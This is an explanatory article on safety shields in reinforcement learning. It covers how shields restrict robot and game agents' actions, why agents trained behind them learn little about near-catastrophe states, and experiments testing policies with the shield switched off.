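# Safety Shields in Reinforcement Learning and the Dangerous States the Agent Never Learns to Handle

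## How a shield works and which states it keeps out of training

A safety shield sits between a learning agent and its environment and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to disaster. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and observing what follows. Engineers use shields because some of those actions can wreck a robot or injure a person. But when a shield works, the agent gets little or no experience of the situations just short of disaster, so its behaviour there remains largely untrained.

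### Learning by trial and error

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The standard mathematical description of such an environment is a Markov decision process, which lists the states and actions and gives, for every state and action, the probability of each next state.

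Reward measures how well the last step went. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with the value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect to collect from a state onwards. Most formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the agent maximises the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The value of an action is the sum the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that had the right value for every action would only need to choose the action with the highest value in each state.

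The agent starts without those values and has to estimate them by exploring, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) notes that current algorithms may need millions of trials, and that simulation turns a catastrophic physical failure into a harmless reset. On a real robot, a fall can damage the machine, as *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) points out, and a reset cannot undo the damage. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) calls learning from scratch on a real system "highly unsafe".

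Engineers can build robots that random exploration does not break. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes one with large motors for its size and joints that cannot make it collide with itself, but making more complex robots equally sturdy could take far more effort. Engineers can also keep training in simulation, but simulators have errors. Early policies in the Open Ant project earned high rewards in simulation for behaviour that the physical robot could not reproduce. These limits are why researchers want agents that keep learning in the real world and avoid catastrophic actions even as they learn. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) treats this requirement as central to the field, and shields are one way to meet it.

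### From a safety rule to a set of permitted actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields to learning agents. Researchers had proposed shields two years earlier to enforce safety in conventional control systems. One of the method's two inputs is a safety rule of the type "something bad never happens", written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always or in the next step. In their worked example, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after opening or closing, to limit wear.

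The other input is an abstract model of the environment, much coarser than the real one. For the tank, it records that water flows out at between 0 and 1 litre per second, and flows in at between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The model can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, such as how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because the agent will learn that. But the model has to allow for everything the real tank can do.

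An algorithm then combines rule and model into a game between the agent's side and the environment. The environment may pick any development that the model allows, including the worst one, and the agent's side answers with an action. For the tank, the game has 602 states. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to solve such a game backwards:

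1. Start with the set of unsafe states, those in which the rule has already failed.
2. Add every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment has some reply that leads into the set.
3. Repeat until a pass adds nothing new.

The remaining states form the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. In each of these states, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the set, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every next state the model allows is in the safe set.

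In the tank, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres while nobody draws any water. The shield therefore acts well before anything has gone wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge because it can reach a point where it has not yet fallen but can no longer brake in time.

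Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield never lets the agent break the rule, however little the agent has learned, and that it blocks no more than it must. Both results hold relative to the model. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model, so it may block actions that are safe in the real environment. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the game moves to what they call a "paradise state", which counts as a win for the agent's side, and every action from then on passes the check. This is reasonable for a proof, but for a user it means that the guarantee can lapse just when the engineers' model is wrong. Könighofer and colleagues therefore ask for a separate fallback in any state outside the safe set, such as braking, landing, or permitting only the least risky action.

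Shields work as intended when their assumptions hold. In a simulated driving task, a car whose shield stayed on throughout learned faster than an unshielded car and never crashed. The unshielded car was still hitting walls when training ended.

A strict shield does have a practical weakness, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe: it blocks any action with even a tiny chance of later disaster, and so may block most actions. Many later shields tolerate some risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

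risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′, and p(s′) is the probability of eventual disaster from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits the action if this risk does not exceed a threshold δ. Small permitted risks can accumulate over many steps, and Heck and colleagues show that standard shields of this type do not guarantee an upper limit on the overall probability of disaster.

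### Offering a list or overwriting the choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent proposes and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one. The 2017 preprint covers both designs, but the version Alshiekh and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2018 describes only the post-shield.

Pre-shields, which give the agent a list of allowed actions, and post-shields, which overwrite unsafe choices, are mathematically close. Heck and colleagues show how to turn a post-shield into a pre-shield, by listing the choices it leaves unchanged, and how to do the reverse, by replacing any choice that is not on the list. The two differ more in practice. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts restrictions on its actions as input, while a post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy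 that no longer learns. Human overseers who veto catastrophic actions work on the same principle as post-shields, as do control-barrier filters, which alter a continuous command such as a steering angle just enough to make it safe.

When the shield overwrites an unsafe action with a safe one, the designer has to decide how to score the agent's original proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. If the designer penalizes the proposal, the agent can learn that it was unsafe without having an accident, but the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. If the designer instead gives the proposal the reward that the safe action earned, an optimal policy may well include unsafe proposals, since the shield always replaces them with safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

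### Five cells and a drop

A small example shows what a shield keeps out of training. A robot stands in a row of cells numbered 0 to 4. Cell 0 is a drop, and falling into it ends the attempt with a reward of −1. Cell 4 is the goal, and reaching it ends the attempt with a reward of 1. All other steps earn nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot starts in cell 3, and its only actions are "left" and "right", which move it one cell.

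In this world the safe set consists of cells 1 to 4, because even in cell 1 the robot can always step right. A minimal shield blocks only "left" in cell 1. A cautious shield prevents the robot from entering cell 1 by blocking "left" in cell 2. Designers may add this margin by hand, or it may result from a strict risk threshold. For example, if the floor in cell 1 is slippery and one in a hundred attempts to step right ends in the drop, entering cell 1 carries a risk of 0.01, so a shield with δ = 0.05 allows the robot to enter but one with δ = 0.001 does not.

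The table shows which experiences each shield allows in the version without the slippery floor. The value column gives the discounted reward the robot receives if it takes the action and then goes straight to the goal.

| State and action | Value | No shield | Minimal shield | Cautious shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, right | 1 | possible | possible | possible |
| Cell 3, left | 0.81 | possible | possible | possible |
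| Cell 2, right | 0.9 | possible | possible | possible |
| Cell 2, left | 0.73 | possible | possible | blocked |
| Cell 1, right | 0.81 | possible | possible | never reached |
| Cell 1, left | −1 | possible | blocked | never reached |

After training, the robot works where an occasional gust of wind can push it into cell 1. This is a near-catastrophe state, meaning that one wrong action leads to disaster but a good action can still avert it. How well the robot is prepared for cell 1 depends on which states the shield kept out of training.

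With the minimal shield, the robot has probably been in cell 1 before and left it by stepping right, so its experience of that cell lacks only the blocked action. Because the robot never experienced the result of "left" there, the data doesn't include the one negative number in the table, unless the designer supplied a penalty in its place.

The cautious shield keeps the whole boundary state out of training, including the step that would rescue the robot. Real shields routinely produce such margins. In a test by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent crossed slippery tiles near lava under thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and the threshold determined the minimum distance it had to keep. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in wind that had a 5% chance of displacing it. The drone learned to fly between two buildings under thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, but under a threshold of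 zero it learned to fly around them and so got no practice flying in the gap.

In a variant tested in the *SafeExplorer* experiments, a separate recovery controller takes over whenever a simulated walking robot leaves a predefined region. The region is drawn conservatively, so the controller takes over far more often than the robot would actually fall. Falls during training dropped by factors of 21 to 255 compared with a standard algorithm. The training data still include the boundary states, but the recovery controller chooses the actions in them.

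Some states outside the safe set still offer a chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose the gust leaves the robot in cell 1 sliding towards the drop, on a floor whose grip varies. No action is certain to stop it, so the backward computation classes the state as unsafe, even though a prompt "right" might work most of the time. In the water tank, survival can depend on luck alone. If the valve closes when the level is about three litres, it has to stay closed even though the tank may run dry, so the shield forbids closing it at that level. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the tank may survive if the level happens to hold steady for a step. A shield built on the worst case ignores these chances, and an agent trained behind it gets no practice in taking them.

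The border between these last two cases depends on the model. On the slippery floor, a shield with zero tolerance puts cell 1 outside the safe set, although the robot would escape 99 times in 100. The states a shield treats as unsafe and removes from training can therefore range from those where disaster is certain to those with a small residual risk.

Könighofer and colleagues list two advantages of shielding: the agent spends its trials in safe states, and it frequently learns faster. They also warn that experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise. The shield itself can lack data about what it blocks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that adapt as new data arrive, and its method has to weigh safety against the need for data on actions the shield does not currently allow.

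None of this matters for the robot in cell 1 as long as a correct shield is running and has time to act. But an operator may have removed the shield after training, the shield's model may have left out wind, or the shield may respond only once the robot is already sliding. In each case, the policy alone determines the next action, in a state about which it learned little or nothing in training.

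## Why the policy learns nothing about blocked actions and unvisited states

In the five-cell example, the cautious shield keeps a whole state out of training, while the minimal shield only prevents the policy from learning what a blocked action would have done.

### Missing states and the coverage coefficient

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning study how much an agent can learn from a fixed, incomplete set of recorded steps when it cannot try anything itself. A shielded agent collects its own data, but further training never takes it into the states that the shield excludes, so it faces the same limits in those states.

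The usual way to compare training with deployment starts from the state-visitation distribution, the share of its time that a policy spends in each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s)

The sum runs over all time steps t, and P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The discount factor γ gives early steps more weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The same formula works for state-action pairs, with d(s, a) as the share of each pair.

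Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, compare d(s, a) with μ(s, a), the share of the recorded data that the pair makes up. The coverage coefficient C, which they call the concentrability coefficient, is the smallest number for which

d(s, a) ≤ C · μ(s, a)

holds for every pair. It is the largest ratio of deployment visits to training visits.

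Suppose the robot in the five-cell example trained with the minimal shield, and stepping right from cell 1 made up 1% of its training steps. If gusts of wind raise that share to 5% in deployment, C is at least 5. Under the cautious shield, the robot never entered cell 1 in training, so the training share is 0 and no finite C satisfies the inequality, however well the data cover the other cells.

An infinite C removes the error guarantees that offline learning otherwise has. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a deliberately pessimistic algorithm, which marks down its estimate for an action more heavily the less often that action occurs in the data. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most

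min{ 1/(1 − γ), √( S·C / ((1 − γ)⁵·N) ) }

up to constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and N the number of recorded steps. As long as C is finite, more data help: four times as many steps halve the second term. A C of 5 instead of 1 means that the learner needs five times as much data for the same guarantee. When C is infinite, only 1/(1 − γ) remains, and this is the largest total reward that any policy can collect. A policy that earns nothing at all would satisfy that bound.

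A better algorithm would not solve the problem. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the worst-case error of any learning method, and this bound likewise grows with C, up to a ceiling of order 1/(1 − γ). For a simpler, one-step version of the problem, they explain that an algorithm has "absolutely no basis" for finding the best action for a state if that action never occurs in the data.

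The value of C depends on which policy's visits count as deployment. The bound above uses the visits of the best policy, so the data only have to cover what a good policy would do. The minimal shield keeps "left" in cell 1 out of the data, but this does not raise C because a good policy never steps left there. The cautious shield keeps all of cell 1 out of the data, which does raise C because even a perfect policy has to act when the wind puts the robot there. The theorem assumes that the environment follows the same rules in training and deployment, and the gust fits this assumption if we treat it as an attempt that starts in cell 1. Older definitions take the largest C over all policies, so a single blocked action makes C infinite.

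If the same shield stays on and keeps the robot out of cell 1, the data may be excellent. C equals 1 when the training data match the best policy's behaviour exactly, as with expert demonstrations, and a well-trained agent behind a shield can come close to this. The same data can therefore be nearly ideal for deployment with the shield but give no guarantee without it. A later section uses C to bound collisions after a safety filter is removed.

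The theorem concerns the worst case and treats states as entries in a table, so nothing learned about one state applies to another. A neural network may still act well in a state it never visited, because it responds similarly to similar inputs, but an infinite C means that the data cannot guarantee this.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also note that the guarantee can still hold if the uncovered pairs make up only a small share of deployment visits, with an extra error that depends on that share. This does little to ensure safety, because the error is an average. If one attempt in a thousand starts in cell 1 and the robot always falls into the drop from there, its average reward decreases by only about 0.002.

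Narrow data can also make the shield itself unreliable. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, built safety filters for simulated quadrotors (four-rotor drones) using models fitted to recorded flights. Their earlier recordings came from a trained policy with slight random noise added to its commands. Only about 3% of the variation in those commands was independent of the drone's state, so the fitting procedure could hardly separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state in which the policy gave it. On one drone, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so the model had the wrong sign for the last motor.

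The filter's margin should have covered the model's error on 95% of steps, and it did on flights by the policy that had collected the data. On policies that reinforcement learning produced afterwards, it covered the error on as few as 3% of steps. Recomputing the margin from a new policy's flights made it 5 to 13 times larger. Recording data with much stronger random variation in the commands worked better, and raised coverage to between 88% and 96% on the quadrotor tasks. The earlier recordings had too little variety in the drone's commands at the states it visited, and a shield that blocks actions creates the same type of gap.

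### What happens to the score of a blocked action

When an agent chooses from a list of actions, its policy network usually gives each action a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of an action is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. A pre-shield offers the agent only permitted actions. Designers often build one by masking, which means replacing the score of each blocked action with a huge negative number so that its probability is practically zero.

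Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show how masking affects learning in an example with four actions, each with a score of 1. If the agent picks action 1 and earns a reward of 1 without a mask, the update changes the four scores in the proportions +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the designer masks action 3, the proportions become +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the masked action gets an update of exactly zero. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is a correct update for the masked policy, so masking doesn't harm learning as long as the mask stays on.

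The five-cell example shows what can happen when the mask comes off. Give the robot a third action, "stay", and let the minimal shield mask "left" in cell 1. All scores start at 0. Suppose training raises the score of "right" to 3 and leaves "stay" at 0. With the mask on, the robot steps right about 95% of the time and otherwise waits. The score of "left" is still 0, because no update ever reached it. Without the mask its probability is

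e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁰ + e³) = 1 / (2 + e³) ≈ 0.045

The robot therefore has a 4.5% chance of stepping off the edge on each visit to cell 1. Over 20 visits, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − (1 − 0.045)²⁰, or about 60%.

These figures may be too low. In the example by Huang and Ontañón, the updates add up to zero, so whatever one permitted action gains, the others lose. If the scores started at 0, such updates would produce a gap of 3 by raising "right" to 1.5 and lowering "stay" to −1.5. The robot would behave exactly as before while the mask was on, but without it "left" would have a probability of about 17.5%, and the chance of a fall within 20 visits would be about 98%. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in a factory-planning task, where training lowers the scores of permitted actions that perform poorly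 but leaves the scores of forbidden actions unchanged.

An operator could instead always run the action with the highest score. That would keep the robot safe here, since "right" scores highest, but it is not safe in general. Suppose an agent estimates the value of each action, every step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds nothing. The direct route from cell 1 then has a value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. If the estimate for "left" is still at its initial value of 0, it is the highest, and the robot steps off the edge the first time it reaches cell 1 without a mask.

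All these calculations treat each cell separately, but a neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update in one cell also shifts the scores in others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this effect for a policy whose last layer is linear. The score of action a in state s is φ(s)·wₐ, where φ(s) is the list of features the network computes for the state and wₐ is a list of weights for the action. An update in state s moves wₐ along φ(s), so it changes the score of a in another state s* in proportion to φ(s*)·φ(s), which measures how much the features of the two states overlap.

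This can help the robot. "Left" is a poor move in cells 2 and 3, where the minimal shield permits it, so training lowers its score there. If the network gives cell 1 similar features, the score of "left" drops in cell 1 as well, and the 4.5% shrinks. But if the robot also trains in corridors where the goal is on the left, training raises the score of "left" in many states, and some of that increase may carry over to the edge of the drop.

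Sharing parameters across states can also suppress the action that would save the agent. Zabounidis and colleagues studied agents trained without masks in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The action "descend" works only on a staircase, so training made it less likely in the other places the agent visited early on. Its probability on staircases also fell, from about 2.3% at the start to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, mostly before the agent had reached many staircases. The researchers prove that this decline is exponential under certain conditions. Emergency braking could be suppressed in the same way. It wastes time in ordinary driving, so training lowers its score there, and the lower score may carry over to the near-catastrophe state in which braking is the only good action. A shield that masks dangerous actions does not prevent this, because braking is permitted.

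Both studies also tested what happens without the mask. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to collect resources in a small real-time strategy game. The mask restricted which unit an agent could command and which it could attack. On the largest map, only about 2 of 576 positions held a unit the agent could command. With the mask on, the agents averaged 40 on all four map sizes. Without it, the same agents scored 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next, and about 17 on the two largest. On those two maps, they chose a position without a valid unit 150 to 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

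Huang and Ontañón point out that the agents still did useful work. Agents trained without a mask and penalised for each invalid command scored at most 1 on the three larger maps. But in this game an invalid command only wastes a turn. A robot that chose "left" once in cell 1 would have no further turns to recover, so a score of 17 out of 40 overstates how well an agent would do after its safety mask is removed.

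Zabounidis and colleagues tested agents that had trained with masks blocking invalid actions, which they define to include actions with catastrophic outcomes, such as walking into lava, as well as impossible ones. In Craftax, these agents scored between 30.4 and 45.6 with the true masks, depending on the network design, but all scored −0.9 without them. In a much easier corridor task, scores fell from close to the maximum of 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3 without the true masks.

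One likely reason for the difference between the two studies is that the Craftax mask ruled out every invalid action, while the strategy-game mask covered only part of each command. The strategy-game agents still had to learn which of the remaining parameters made sense. The Craftax network never had to distinguish states in which an action works from states in which it doesn't. Zabounidis and colleagues found that, in a network trained with masks, the features of these two groups of states had a correlation of about 0.8 or more.

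Masked agents were then trained to predict, as a side task, which actions were valid in each state. The correlation fell to about 0.4. When the agent's own predictions replaced the true masks, the best design scored 43.2, close to the 43.9 of an agent that had never used a mask. The prediction task needs correct labels for blocked actions, which a shield can supply during training. But the resulting agent still relies on a mask, and this learned mask can make mistakes.

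### Many proposals, one executed action

In continuous control, a safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible. For example, a drone command can be written as a point (thrust, tilt), with the safe commands forming a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The filter leaves points inside the square alone and moves any other point to the nearest point on the square's edge. The proposals (3, 0.5), (2, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.5) therefore all become the same command, (1, 0.5). The effect is stronger at the corner, where every proposal with both coordinates above 1 becomes (1, 1).

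Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. It causes trouble for a common family of algorithms that train two networks together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of each action. The actor shifts its proposals in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. Since (1.1, 0.5), (2, 0.5) and (3, 0.5) all lead to the same executed action, they earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, so a correct critic gives them the same value. An actor that proposes (3, 0.5) therefore gets no signal to move left, towards the square, but does get a signal to move up or down, because that changes the executed action. If the best command is (0, 0.5), in the middle of the safe region, the actor may never find it.

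While the filter is on, the drone performs somewhat worse because it executes (1, 0.5) instead of (0, 0.5). If the operator removes the filter, the drone executes (3, 0.5), a command that is far outside the safe region and that training did nothing to discourage.

Designers can fit a filter into training in two ways. They can treat it as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm works with the proposed action and must learn the filter's effect from data. Or they can treat it as the last layer of the policy, so the critic evaluates only executed actions and the algorithm calculates how each one depends on the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For one class of algorithms, which choose actions at random and whose critic evaluates states instead of actions, they also prove that the two designs produce identical updates at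 every step.

The designs differ for algorithms with a deterministic policy, which always proposes the same action in the same state. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm needs the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal. For the proposal (3, 0.5), the horizontal part of that derivative is exactly zero, because a small horizontal change in the proposal doesn't change the executed action. At the corner both parts are zero, so learning from that state stops entirely. If the filter is in the environment, the flat region exists only in the critic's estimates, and errors in those estimates may leave enough slope for the actor to keep updating. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage when the filter is part of the policy.

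They tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and managing a building's heating and electricity costs. They trained seven agents for each set-up. With TD3, a widely used algorithm with a deterministic policy, the two designs did about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better, and several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. With A2C, which belongs to the class of algorithms covered by the proof, the two designs gave the same results.

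Penalties can restore the missing signal. If the filter is part of the environment, the designer subtracts w times the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action from the reward. In the drawing, the penalty is 4w for (3, 0.5), w for (2, 0.5), and zero for (1, 0.5), so training pushes the actor towards the square. The weight w needs to be chosen carefully, because large weights made performance much worse on the pendulum.

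If the filter is part of the policy, one option is to add the squared distance to the actor's training objective at each step. This pulls proposals only to the edge of the safe region, where the distance reaches zero. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties, which can also lead the actor into the interior. The second critic did better on the pendulum, quadrotor and building tasks, where safety and good performance mostly coincide. The simpler distance term did better on the obstacle course, where the shortest safe route runs along the edge. With the better of the two, TD3 with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

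These experiments measured returns and how often the filter had to step in, so they offer only indirect evidence about how a policy behaves without its filter. They show that aliasing can disrupt learning even when the filter stays on, and Kushwaha and Biron observed the same with their barrier filters. When the two treated the filter as part of the environment, 4 of 10 training runs stalled completely because the critic had become flat. Penalizing the filter's corrections removed the stalls, but training the critic on executed actions did not.

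### Which action to store

After each step, the learning algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When a shield has replaced the agent's proposed action, the designer has to choose which action to record. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four options.

The table applies them to the five-cell robot. The robot in cell 1 proposes "left", and a post-shield executes "right" instead, which takes it to cell 2. The last column gives the value the learner would assign to "left" in cell 1 if the robot then goes straight to the goal. The true value of "left" without a shield is −1.

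| What the designer stores | Record | Learned value of "left" in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | cell 1, left, reward 0, cell 2 | 0.81 |
| Proposed action with a penalty p | cell 1, left, reward −p, cell 2 | 0.81 − p |
| Executed action | cell 1, right, reward 0, cell 2 | none |
| Penalised proposal and executed action | both of the two records above | 0.81 − p |

If the designer stores the proposed action without a penalty, the learner would wrongly learn that "left" leads to cell 2 and is worth as much as "right". This is the simplest form of action aliasing. A policy that breaks ties at random would step off the edge half the time once the shield was removed. Storing the executed action avoids this error but, like masking, provides no data on "left". With a penalty of any size p, "left" ranks below "right", but only p = 1.81 would give "left" its true value.

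With a mask over a list of actions, the agent can only propose actions the mask permits, so the proposed and executed actions are always the same and the designer does not have to choose between them. The designer also cannot penalise the agent for proposing a blocked action, because it never proposes one.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four options on a simulated quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane. They trained each of five algorithms ten times. One type of shield replaced unsafe actions with a random safe action, and another replaced them with the nearest safe action. For both types, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The average reward also exceeded that of agents trained without a shield. A constant penalty was enough to achieve this. The Snake experiments in the next section also penalize blocked actions.

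Storing the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, helped when the shield chose the nearest safe action but did harm when it chose a random one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because a random replacement is often an action the current policy would almost never have taken. The harm was most visible with PPO, one of the algorithms that assume their training data come from the current policy. The researchers advise using the penalty where possible and storing executed actions only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's behaviour. They also warn that a penalty can fail in other environments, for example if the agent finds an unintended way to collect reward.

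Fewer interventions mean that the policy itself proposes safe actions more often in the states that the shield allowed the agents to reach. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to remove the shield, but it doesn't show what the policy would do in other states. Under the cautious shield, the five-cell robot can propose "left" in cell 2, and a penalty there teaches it to keep away from cell 1. The robot never enters cell 1, so it never proposes an action there, and none of the four options stores any record of that cell.

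## Formally derived shields, and tests with the shield switched off

In a switch-off test, researchers train a policy behind a shield, then remove the shield and count the accidents to see how the policy behaves on its own. Two studies from 2022 ran this test with formally derived shields, and their results appear to conflict. In one, agents trained behind a shield did worse without it than agents that had never had one. In the other, the shield-trained agents did better, and they had hardly any accidents when the researchers removed the shield gradually.

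### A shield that prepares for the next crossing

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. A learning agent steered one snake, and an already trained agent steered the other. The shield had to keep the learner's snake from hitting its opponent or its own body.

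Two snakes can lie on a map in too many ways to check them all in advance. For a map of similar size, an earlier shield that looked 10 steps ahead took about six hours to compute. The online shield calculates only what the agent is about to need. A snake can choose a direction only at crossings, so the shield uses the time the snake spends in a corridor to prepare for the next crossing:

1. It works out where both snakes could be when the agent reaches the crossing, using a model that gives a probability for each choice the opponent might make.
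2. For each corridor leading out of the crossing, it calculates v, the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps if the agent plays as safely as possible after entering that corridor.
3. It blocks every corridor for which v is too high.

If the opponent picks a corridor in the meantime, the shield can update its calculation. The researchers set it to look 15 steps ahead, and in their timing tests even a 17-step calculation never took more than a second. The shield cannot detect dangers more than 15 steps ahead, so the snake can still arrive at a crossing where every exit is risky.

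There are two ways to decide when v is too high. The relative rule compares each corridor with the safest one available, whose collision probability is v*, and permits a corridor if

δ · v ≤ v*

If the safest corridor carries a 2% risk, δ = 0.5 permits risks of up to 4%, and δ = 1 permits only the safest corridor. A larger δ therefore makes this shield stricter, whereas it loosened the risk-threshold shields described earlier. The relative rule never blocks every corridor, but when one carries no risk, v* is 0 and the rule blocks every corridor that carries any risk.

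The absolute rule permits a corridor if v is at most a fixed number λ. If no corridor qualifies, the shield permits only the safest one. The switch-off tests used this rule, with λ = 0.01 as a strict setting and λ = 0.5 as a lenient one.

In a first experiment, an agent playing a snake game received only the distance to the next apple as input, so it could not learn to avoid the other snake. With its shield on, it never lost a training game to a collision and later won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without a shield.

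### Telling the agent what the shield blocked

With an ordinary pre-shield, the agent gets no data about blocked corridors. Könighofer and colleagues also tested an "informed shield." Whenever the agent reaches a crossing where the shield blocks corridors, the learning algorithm receives a reward of −100 for each one, as if the agent had tried it. Unlike the penalties described earlier, this one applies even if the agent never proposes the blocked action.

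The penalty is the same as for losing a game and does not depend on the size of the risk. With λ = 0.01, a corridor with a 2% chance of a collision brings the same −100 as one with certain death. With λ = 0.5, the agent gets no warning about a corridor with a 40% risk and can learn about the danger only by crashing.

The researchers trained two types of agent with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The network received the map, both snakes and the apples as input. The cautious agent earned 30 points for each apple and 100 for winning by eating, but nothing extra for cutting off its opponent. The reckless agent earned 10 for each apple and 100 for any win, so it had a reason to approach the other snake. Both lost 100 points for a defeat. For a tie, the cautious agent lost 100 and the reckless agent lost 50.

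Each type trained for 270,000 steps under four conditions: without a shield, with an ordinary strict shield, and with an informed shield at each of the two thresholds. During training, every shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded one.

Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and ran the current policy for 1,000 games without a shield. The ranking reversed in these tests. For both the cautious and the reckless agent, the version trained without a shield earned more and lost fewer games to collisions. The cautious agent learned little about safety from the ordinary shield or the lenient informed shield, but the strict informed shield clearly reduced its collisions. The gap between training with and without a shield was larger for the reckless agent, even with the informed shields.

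After training, Könighofer and colleagues ran each reckless policy for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with the strict shield:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Ordinary shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
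| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the four policies won between 906 and 925 of 1,000 games. That range means little, because two equally good policies could easily differ by 10 or 20 wins. With the shield off, the gap between 870 and 698 wins is far too large to be explained by chance in the games. It could still partly reflect chance in training, because the paper reports one result for each condition and no spread across repeated training runs.

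While the strict shield was on, the policies lost no games to collisions and lost only when the opponent finished its apples first. The drop in wins after the shield was removed therefore gives a rough idea of how much each policy depended on it. The drop was 43 wins for the agent trained without a shield, 208 for the one trained with the ordinary shield, 143 for the strict informed shield and 184 for the lenient one. Even the policy that had learned from real crashes was safer with a shield. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that guaranteed safety requires a shield during use, whether or not the agent trained with one.

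The strict informed shield closed a little less than half of the gap between 698 and 870 wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that its penalties come too early, since they apply to a choice that could lead to a crash several steps later, and the agent may find it hard to connect the two. Another possible reason, based on the cautious shield in the five-cell example, is that the penalties mark the entrances to dangerous corridors but the snake gets little practice inside them. Once the shield is off, one wrong turn can put the snake in a position it has rarely or never had to escape from.

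### Six tasks in which the agent cannot see everything

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) studied agents that see only part of the state. In one of their tasks, a robot crosses a grid of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. It can observe only whether it has reached a trap or the exit.

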